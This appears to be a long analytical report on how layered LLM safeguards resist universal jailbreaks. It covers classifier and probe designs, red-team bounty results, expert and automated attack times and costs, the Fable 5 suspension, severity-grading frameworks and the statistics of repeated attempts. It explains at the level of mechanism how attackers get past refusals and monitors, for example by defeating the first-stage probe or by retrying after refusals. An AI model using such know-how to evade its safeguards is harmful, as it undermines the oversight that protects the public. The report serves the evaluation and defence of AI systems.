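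To reduce the compute required, the researchers added a lightweight classifier that scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total, to a stronger classifier that makes the decision. Since a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a second check, the first classifier can flag exchanges far more readily than one that blocks requests by itself. The two-stage system used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from a newer model in the second stage and better engineering.

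The third change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on the protected model's activations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They also average the probe's score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't cause a block.

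In a static test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe let through almost as few attacks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The two tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for this average on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

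In the final system, the probe scores everything and passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the external classifier. For those exchanges the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a combined score above zero, a threshold invented for illustration. An exchange that scores 2 on the probe and −1.5 on the classifier has a combined score of about 0.4, so the system blocks it even though the classifier alone would have let it through. The classifier can't make up for the probe in the same way. It never sees an exchange whose probe score is too low to move on, so an attacker who defeats the probe gets past both.

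The probe's own strength therefore matters. Anthropic argues that attackers can trick a model into a harmful answer much more easily than they can manipulate its internal states. Derya and Sunar did manipulate them, but in a small model to which they had full access, and customers of a hosted service don't have that access. Google DeepMind's results with its Gemini probe are more worrying, because the probe missed many requests that another AI model had merely reworded, and an attacker can reword requests without seeing inside the target model.

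### What the red-teamers found

Cunningham and colleagues tested all four designs by offering outsiders maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 for breaking them. Participants had to find one method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An AI system graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted if it met at least half as many items as one from a model without safeguards. Attacks that succeeded on more than five questions were called "high-risk vulnerabilities" and are listed in the table as serious weaknesses. The table also shows the computing power each design used, with the original classifiers set at 100.

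| System | Serious weaknesses | Testers' queries | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system with probes | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

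Four attacks on the original pair got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did, and it took 100 hours. No attack on the final system did, in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, though testers found its one serious weakness after 30 hours.

The counts are small, so the ranking is less certain than it looks. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in 198,000 queries. At the original system's rate they would have found between three and four, and at the two-stage system's rate about two, so the final system's apparent improvement over the two-stage system could easily be luck. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer designs taken together, which had eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the original's rate.

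Anthropic also changed the test for the two later systems. It raised the top reward, replaced four of the questions and gave testers the old questions with their checklists. These changes should have made the testers more effective, which makes the low rates more impressive. But Anthropic stopped charging their queries against a credit allowance. Testers who don't have to spend credits may send more queries for each idea, which would lower the number of weaknesses found per query without making the system any stronger.

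The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the comparison. Anthropic reports that the final system refused 0.05 per cent of queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 87 per cent less than the 0.38 per cent refused by the first version. But Anthropic's later copy of the first version refused only 0.073 per cent of ordinary traffic. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, and slightly higher than the rates of the two designs before it. The fall in computing cost is much larger and harder to dispute. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first version.

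### What counts as universal

Cunningham and colleagues begin by defining a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. By that definition, testers found a universal jailbreak of the final system in 30 hours, since its serious weakness worked on six or seven of the eight questions. Anthropic states in its summary of this work that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak of the final system, which is true if a universal jailbreak must answer all eight.

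Both definitions are reasonable. If the jailbreak fails to reveal a step that a weapon depends on, six answers out of eight could be of little use, but the attacker may be able to look up the missing steps elsewhere. A reader who sees only "no universal jailbreak" would not guess that the testers had got this far.

The results also depend on how much detail an answer must contain to count. A jailbreak that recovered 45 per cent of an unguarded model's checklist score on every question would not count, though it might still save an attacker months. An answer can also pass 50 per cent and leave out something essential. Anthropic paid extra for answers that reached 75 per cent, but the headline results don't separate them from the rest.

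Whether a jailbreak is found also depends on who is looking for it. In the reward programme, nobody found a method that answered all eight questions on the two-stage system. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't say how many hours this took. The reward programme may be the better guide for a company worried about ordinary criminals, while the footnote is more relevant if the worry is a well-funded group.

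Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the software surrounding the classifiers could act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole service in the form users will get. Even a classifier that runs correctly in a research test can't protect against traffic that a configuration error keeps from reaching it.

### How long government testers need

Almost all the results so far come from the company that built the safeguards. The AI Security Institute provides the main outside check, because leading developers let it test their systems, often before release. It has measured how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, gave further figures in his December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*.

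| Model | Kind of harmful request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading models | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later model, released six months afterwards | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| A single model, tested on two kinds of request | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same single model | Other categories | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |

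The rise from ten minutes to over seven hours is about fortyfold, which the institute cites as evidence that some safeguards have improved substantially. It credits extra layers of protection, including new refusal training at OpenAI and Constitutional Classifiers, and faster fixes for newly discovered jailbreaks. This is the best independent support for the view that layers make attacks take more effort. The institute also expects a novice would have taken far longer than its experts.

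The comparison covers only two models, and one expert team tested both. The testers broke the earlier model with a jailbreak that was already public, so the ten minutes measure how long they took to find and apply a known method. They had to invent a new attack for the later model, so the fortyfold rise partly reflects whether anyone had already published an attack that worked on it. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". He adds that attackers have been improving along with defenders, and that developers are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries.

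The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The time needed to find one depends heavily on the company and the subject. Davies reports that his team needed about 30 minutes for some of the latest models and about five hours for others. He attributes the difference to investment. The institute's data from a public competition support this explanation, because a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack. If he is right, developers can make attacks harder by spending more on safeguards, but can't expect smarter models to be harder to attack without that spending.

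The GPT-5.5 result is newer but concerns cyberattacks, so it doesn't extend the biological trend. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours compares well with the ten minutes Davies gave for non-biological requests, but the figures come from different models. GPT-5.6, the next model in the series, may not have done much better. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the ones reported to it before release.

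Even a firm upward trend would not show whether safeguards fail suddenly, because the institute records only when one team succeeded on each model, not how the chance of a break grew with the hours spent.

### The price of an automated search

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates the dollar cost of attacking four leading models. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into basic parts, built a program that recombined them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, cybersecurity and other dangerous subjects. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and calculated what an attacker using the program would spend to find one.

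FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its method would cost more than $14,000. Breaking the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. An attacker could get past Grok 4.5's safeguards on every subject tested for $58, or on cybersecurity alone for $24. FAR.AI attributes the best models' resistance to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences.

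This evidence comes from outside the companies, although FAR.AI had previously red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers. It fits the layered view, since the models with the most safeguards cost the most to break. But the program searched only combinations of known techniques, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. Its headline prices also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, the researchers estimate that an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

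Expertise probably also explains most of the gap between FAR.AI's $14,000 price and the hours the government institute needed. At $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's work would cost only $3,000, and the institute's people reportedly broke some pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 within hours. They could think of new methods and adapt them to the system, while the program used only its stock of parts. The institute's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers also cost little to run, once its researchers had spent months developing it. So layered safeguards seem to have made it much more expensive to reuse public attack methods, but so far they have done less to slow down skilled people who can invent new ones.

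The institute thinks even a temporary obstacle is worth having. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so dangerous abilities will eventually reach unprotected systems. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay that moment and give governments and others time to prepare. The delay is shorter if any leading model is poorly defended, because an attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can spend $58 on Grok 4.5 instead.

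## How much one successful jailbreak opens

A jailbreak that took six hours or $14,000 to find may get an attacker answers to only one question or to nearly all of them. People who expect safeguards to collapse think the first real success usually opens most of a domain. Companies that rely on layered safeguards think most jailbreaks open very little, and that broad ones are rare and expensive.

### Why one method can work on many requests

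A jailbreak that defeats a model's caution about ransomware may also defeat its caution about nerve agents, because refusals on different subjects seem to share much of the same mechanism. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in the activations, which is a pattern across the thousands of numbers that a model computes for each word. The more strongly the pattern is present, the more likely the model is to refuse. Requests about quite different harms produced the same pattern, so anything that suppresses it should weaken refusal across all of them. Customers of a hosted service can't alter the activations directly, but they can influence them through the wording of a request, which may be why one phrasing can work on unrelated subjects.

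In 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that several directions in the same model could each control refusal, some of them largely independent of one another. There are still far fewer of these directions than harmful things a person can ask for. The same year Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. In those cases, a probe could detect the harmfulness even after refusal training has failed. Derya and Sunar's replacement for JBShield, which was much harder to beat, also suggests this.

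Another shared weakness is at the start of the answer. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on what it has already written. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the model's choices for the first few words. A model that begins by declining goes on declining, but one that begins by complying has had little training to stop. Refusals open in much the same way whatever the subject, so a method that gets past the opening on one subject can work on others. Qi and colleagues also found that training a model to recover from a bad start made it more resistant to attack. An output classifier is less exposed to this weakness because it keeps scoring the answer as it grows.

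Classifiers can fail broadly for a different reason. A company usually applies one boundary to a whole domain. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses fast classifiers to decide whether a conversation is about biology or cybersecurity, and passes only those conversations to a slower "safety reasoner" that compares them with its policy. If the fast classifiers fail to recognise the subject, the slower check doesn't run, whatever harmful task the user is attempting. On Sol and Terra, the two more capable models, OpenAI runs additional fast classifiers on the activations, and a flag from any one of them triggers the slower check.

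On a deliberately difficult set of test conversations, OpenAI's system caught 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biology cases but 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity ones. Much of the difference probably comes from how closely harmful security work resembles legitimate security work.

A working jailbreak is not always broad, and the nearest thing to a count of how many are comes from FAR.AI. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) tested each model with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert-guided ones worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. If FAR.AI counted each attack once, roughly three in four expert-guided attacks on Grok and nearly half of those on Gemini were this broad. The expert-guided attacks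 on Grok were also much more likely than random ones to work in three or more of the five domains.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the count includes only attacks that opened at least three quarters of a domain. It would help to know how many opened a tenth or a half, because many partial successes would mean that a safeguard fails gradually rather than holding completely until an attack opens everything.

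### The over-blocking band as a buffer

Anthropic accepts that users will sometimes get past Fable 5's classifiers and tries to limit what they can reach when they do. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places cybersecurity requests on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. The classifier over-blocks requests that fall between its boundary and the ambiguous requests in the middle.

Anthropic then distinguishes jailbreaks by how far along the line they reach. A minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the band, or occasionally from the ambiguous region, but none of the core harmful behaviour. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks both reach that core. Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks low to moderate in severity because an attacker can do little with just one.

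Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier scores 100 harmful requests: ten at 0.65, eighty at 0.75 and ten at 0.95. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers any request's score by a fixed amount. The table shows how many of the harmful requests then get through with a narrow band, where the company blocks everything from 0.5 upwards, and with a wide band, where it blocks everything from 0.3.

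| Drop in score | Harmful requests opened, narrow band | Harmful requests opened, wide band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 90 |

With the wide band, the safeguard withstands a disguise that would have opened 90 requests with the narrow one. The jump from 10 to 90 still happens two rows further down. In this example, a disguise has to lower the scores further to cause the jump, but the jump is just as abrupt because the harmful requests cluster just as closely. The example covers only broad jailbreaks, since it assumes that a disguise lowers every score equally. Real disguises don't, and one that lowers the score of a single kind of request gives a narrow jailbreak.

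The band blocks harmless requests from honest users, though Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes that let through many more harmless biology requests than at launch. A wide band will also tend to produce more jailbreak reports, and a larger share of trivial ones, because anyone who gets a blocked harmless request answered has technically bypassed a safeguard. The company and an outsider can then disagree about whether a report matters, as Anthropic and the US government did three days after Fable 5 came out.

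### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public. In the month before launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Within days of the launch, a hacker publicly claimed to have one that worked through prompting alone. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported.

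On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an export-control order suspending access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic is the source for the letter's contents and for most of what is known about the government's reasoning. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, says that the letter cited national security authorities without describing the concern in detail, and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several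 software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker might use to break in. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Officials had reasons to take the jailbreak seriously. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using that ability in Fable 5. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* repeats a claim that the National Security Agency had Mythos breaking into classified systems within hours. Anyone who learned on 12 June that outsiders had bypassed the safeguards could not have known whether the same technique would unlock far more dangerous abilities. If it did, waiting for a full investigation would have given attackers more time to use them. The order also covered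 Mythos 5, which is unaffected by a bypass of Fable 5's classifiers. This suggests that officials were worried about the underlying model as well as the jailbreak.

Anthropic complied but objected. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. Anthropic had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help detect successful jailbreaks, although the change was unpopular with them.

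Anthropic then tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon researchers' findings. Several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had got past safeguards only in the over-blocking band and had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

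This is strong evidence about what Amazon obtained, but it shows less about what the technique could have obtained. Findings that weaker models can reproduce don't show what the technique can do on problems those models can't solve. Anthropic would have needed to test it on such problems, and its public account doesn't describe doing so.

The classification is also less clear than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic's later list of what the Fable 5 classifiers should stop puts exploit development in the high-risk group and says that Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that list, the one exploit demonstration belongs outside the band. Anthropic calls the episode minor based on its consequences, because the exploit gave an attacker nothing new. Judged by the type of task, it was a narrow harmful jailbreak with a negligible result. Both descriptions are defensible, but a government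 official reading the Amazon report would have seen the type of task first.

The boundary for finding vulnerabilities has the same inherent difficulty. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to let it find the rest. The text of a request does not show which kind of flaw the code contains, so the classifier's decision is a guess.

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for about two weeks and trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and Anthropic states that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker. But the classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained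 that the model was too restrictive when it first came out.

When the new classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code in Anthropic's tests. So unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene, a user who repeats the Amazon work today may get much the same result. This fits Anthropic's claim that little was at stake, but it also means the repair probably did more to satisfy the government than to protect anyone.

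The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after an absence of nearly three weeks. Anthropic said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, had examined the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Techzine judged the jailbreak minor at most and the response outsized, but it admitted to knowing very little about the specifics, and the trade press had only Anthropic's description to rely on.

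### Universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

Before OpenAI launched its next release, GPT-5.6, in July, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in it that allowed far more than the Amazon researchers had shown. OpenAI reports that some of them supported long, multi-step tasks that the model carried out by itself, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public tests of offensive hacking, so an attacker would have had nearly full use of the model.

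The institute's testers had help that a criminal would lack. OpenAI gave them the exact wording of the policy and the reasoning of the model that enforces it, and they could see immediately how each classifier had labelled an attempt. The few hours they often needed to develop a jailbreak are therefore a poor guide to how long an outsider would take. The help matters much less for how many tasks a jailbreak opens, since a finished jailbreak works on as many tasks for someone who copies it as for the expert who developed it. OpenAI mitigated the jailbreaks it knew about, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

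These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbreaks of well-defended models are normally narrow. So is the institute's earlier jailbreak of GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious request in its test. An expert's successful jailbreak can work on a very wide range of requests, even on a model where FAR.AI's public techniques had no success that counted.

OpenAI has a reason for worrying less about narrow jailbreaks, at least in cybersecurity. Serious help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, OpenAI argues, the quality of the work falls and the attacker's cost rises exponentially. Whether it does depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack takes 100 exchanges and the attacker's methods work on 90 per cent of them. If a single refusal ends the attempt, the chance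 of finishing is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 38,000. If the attacker can simply try again after each refusal, the whole attack takes about 111 requests, which is hardly more than the 100 it would take on an unguarded model. OpenAI's argument therefore holds when refusals have lasting consequences, for example when the company closes the account. A jailbreak that works on every exchange avoids the problem altogether.

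OpenAI measured how much of a current model's ability one jailbreak can unlock. It ran the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take a model hundreds of steps to solve. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 83.6 per cent for the model without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. In OpenAI's initial tests with the safeguards running, the jailbroken model solved 10.0 per cent, and after further changes it solved none.

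The jailbreak was universal in the sense that one method could be used for many requests, but with the safeguards running it completed 10 per cent of the tasks. An attacker using it would have had real but patchy help. OpenAI chose this attack because it was the best the automated search had produced, so the others presumably did worse. The institute's jailbreaks may well have done better, since they supported long tasks, but OpenAI gives no comparable percentage for them.

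OpenAI also hired four private testing organisations, which began work on 3 June and continued for more than a month. In their testing, a jailbreak counted as universal if it produced forbidden output on several examples. OpenAI then tried the jailbreaks that met this standard on longer tasks. The standard is much lower than FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters of a domain, so two reports of a "universal jailbreak" may describe jailbreaks that unlock very different amounts of forbidden output.

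### Grading how severe a jailbreak is

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for rating the Amazon finding. Software security has had one for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives each flaw a number so that companies and governments can decide what to fix first. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July.

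The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or merely informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The four axes are capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if only an expert could pick the correct output from many wrong answers. If it provides no gain over existing tools, it is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth.

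The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it if, for instance, the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, the company has no quick fix, or the jailbreak combines dangerously with another one. A narrow jailbreak can therefore be placed at a high level because of a single very harmful answer.

Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and exposed a great many servers. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month and no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large. The other three axes would have added to the score according to how many other flaws the technique could find, how much skill it took to use and how easily an attacker could learn of it. If the same jailbreak lets a present-day model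 find the same flaw, the capability gain is zero because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even if anyone can find and use it in a minute.

By Anthropic's own findings, the Amazon technique would also have scored zero on capability gain, since every model tested could match the exploit and several could match the rest. The scale that came out of the suspension would have put the finding that prompted the suspension on its lowest level. The suspension may have been the kind of mistake a shared scale will prevent, or a company under pressure may have written a scale by which its own incident didn't count. Measuring capability gain makes sense, because an answer freely available elsewhere gives an attacker little. But the grade depends on someone's judgment of what the technique could do beyond the cases in the report.

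Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools it measures a jailbreak against. If one company's model is easy to jailbreak, attackers can in practice use its abilities, so a jailbreak of a better-defended model with similar abilities would get a lower grade. That grade would fairly describe the added risk, but it would also make other companies' failures look less serious because the worst-defended model would set the baseline.

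In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its framework. The forum's members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, as Kumari notes in *Explained*, so the framework represents more of the industry than Anthropic's draft. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it rates jailbreaks on four levels from 0 to 3, and capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the rating. It also measures the gain against a baseline that rises as public tools improve, so Log4Shell would lose its severity under this framework too. The forum is taking comments until 21 December.

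The floor and the ceiling, which are tied to the gain score, correct for the effect of simply adding the scores. A public jailbreak that works everywhere on the first try but gives attackers only slightly more capability than they already had would score 1 for gain and 3 on everything else, for a total of 10 out of 12. A jailbreak that turns the model into an expert attacker, but only on one target and after months of secret specialist work, could total 3. Without the limits, the first would look more than three times as bad as the second. Anthropic's draft stops scoring when the gain is zero, but it still adds the scores when the gain is above zero.

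Neither framework changes who grades jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how companies usually grade the jailbreaks they receive by rules they don't publish. Companies also have a reason to grade low, since a universal jailbreak embarrasses a company that has advertised its testing. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, support Anthropic's scale and want companies to publish their rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. In the longer run they want an outside organisation to receive and grade reports. FAR.AI tests models for many of the developers, so Gleave knows the process well and might also gain from a larger role for outside testers.

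They also point out that the reward programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic for biological, chemical and nuclear jailbreaks require participants to keep their findings confidential. Anthropic's rules apply even to jailbreaks it has already fixed. Its newer programme for Fable 5 cybersecurity jailbreaks lets researchers publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. So in the most dangerous domains, the public learns how broad a jailbreak was only if the company chooses to disclose this.

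### Testing each jailbreak on tasks its finder never saw

The disagreement about breadth would be fairly easy to settle with a held-out test. Testers would assemble a large set of harmful tasks in a domain, show attackers some of them and hide the rest. Each time anyone found a jailbreak, however minor, the testers would run it unchanged on the hidden tasks and record the share on which it worked. They would also run an unguarded version of the model on those tasks, to measure how much the jailbreak reduced the model's ability, and a few weaker models, to see what an attacker could have done without the jailbreak.

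The hidden tasks matter because an attacker who knows the questions can shape the method around them. Participants in the Anthropic reward programme could study its eight questions, and the best attack on the final system worked on six or seven. Even if those eight had been a random sample of a domain, success on six would be consistent with a jailbreak that works on anywhere from about 35 to 97 per cent of the domain, using the usual 95 per cent interval. For a jailbreak that works on 75 of 100 hidden tasks, the range is about 65 to 83 per cent. Eight tasks are too few to separate a jailbreak that opens a third of a domain from one that opens nearly all of it, but a hundred would be enough.

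The important result is how the share of hidden tasks opened varies across many jailbreaks. If testers find 20 jailbreaks, and 17 open less than 5 per cent of the tasks while three open more than 80 per cent, the safeguard tends to fail either very little or almost completely, and the company should worry mainly about how hard those three were to find. If the shares run evenly from 1 to 60 per cent, the safeguard is failing gradually. OpenAI's CyberGym exercise made a similar measurement for one jailbreak. OpenAI could do the same for the rest of its search and publish the percentages without revealing the methods.

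A test like this would also have helped in June. The government feared that the Amazon technique might reach Mythos-level abilities, and Anthropic said it had reached only routine work. Running the technique on a few dozen hidden tasks that weaker models fail would have addressed that question, probably faster than two weeks of negotiation did. CAISI would have been a natural choice to run the test, since Anthropic and the government both accept it as a tester.

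Cybersecurity suits this kind of test because a program can check whether an exploit works. In biology nobody can responsibly carry out the tasks, so testers have to grade written answers against a checklist. Specialists would have to agree on weights for the hidden tasks based on how essential each one is.

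## How the chance of a break grows with attacker effort

A test on hidden tasks would show how much misuse a jailbreak allows. A company also needs to know how likely an attacker is to find one, and how quickly that likelihood rises with effort. Published figures seem to support both a steady rise and a sudden jump, partly because testers use similar names for different measurements.

### What the published rates measure

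Some published rates measure the share of attempts that succeed. Others measure the share of harmful requests, or of attackers, that succeed at least once within a fixed budget. Some testers instead report how long a person or team takes to find a first universal jailbreak.

Confusing the success rate of a single attack with the success rate over several attacks can make a strong result look like a weak one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the start-up launched in December 2026, includes results of more than one kind. Citing the tracker, iAfrica reported that prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. If the 15 attacks were independent and equally likely to work, each had a chance of only about 0.16 per cent. A model that failed on 2.3 per cent of single attacks would be about 15 times easier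 to break per attack, but a headline could give the same figure for both.

Time to a jailbreak is a different measure. The times Davies reported come from one expert team and don't show how many attempts failed before one succeeded. FAR.AI reported a similar measure, the cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak.

Testers also differ on what counts as an attempt. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study by the networking company Cisco, compared single prompts with attacks that continue over several messages. Cisco reported that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74 per cent of the time with a single prompt and 24.68 per cent with several. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 18.10 to 73.35 per cent. The ranking of models also changed. Anthropic's Claude models were among the strongest against single prompts, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest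 success rate in the longer attacks, at 7.89 per cent.

Two measurements per model can't establish the collapse under iterative pressure that the study's subtitle attributes to closed models, because a steady rise in the success rate would also produce a large difference between a short attack and a long one. About ten independent attempts, each with a 2.74 per cent chance of success, would be enough to reach GPT-5.4's higher rate.

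### Why repeated attempts give a smooth curve

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of working, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The term (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the chance that all *k* attempts fail. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1 per cent of the time. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60 per cent chance of working at least once, even though the safeguard does not weaken.

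They also tried this on Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, using 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of their three automated graders counted a success. With 100 answers per request, a grader that only looked for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests. Another grader, a language model that also judged whether an answer was specific and convincing, counted successes on 25. Some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant to the request.

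The gap between the graders matters for any curve of this kind because a grader's mistakes accumulate as attempts increase. Suppose a grader wrongly counts 1 per cent of harmless answers as breaks. After 100 answers to each request, it will have reported a break on about 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never gave harmful help. The measured curve would rise smoothly because of grading errors alone.

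In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues found that success over many attempts followed a regular pattern on most of the leading models they tested. Let *S(k)* be the average share of harmful requests broken within *k* attempts. The pattern was

−log *S(k)* ≈ *a* · *k*⁻ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the type of input. Once most requests have fallen, the left-hand side is close to the share that still hold. The formula then means that this share shrinks by the same factor each time the number of attempts doubles. Mathematicians call such a relationship a power law.

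This was puzzling because, if attempts are independent, the chance that every attempt on a given request fails should shrink exponentially, by the same factor with each additional attempt, which is faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, resolved the puzzle using the 2024 data on 159 harmful requests. Each request did follow its own exponential curve. The slower power law appeared only in the average, because requests differ enormously in difficulty and the hardest ones take far more attempts to break. An invented example with three requests shows the effect.

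| Attempts | Easy request (10% per attempt) | Medium request (1%) | Hard request (0.1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
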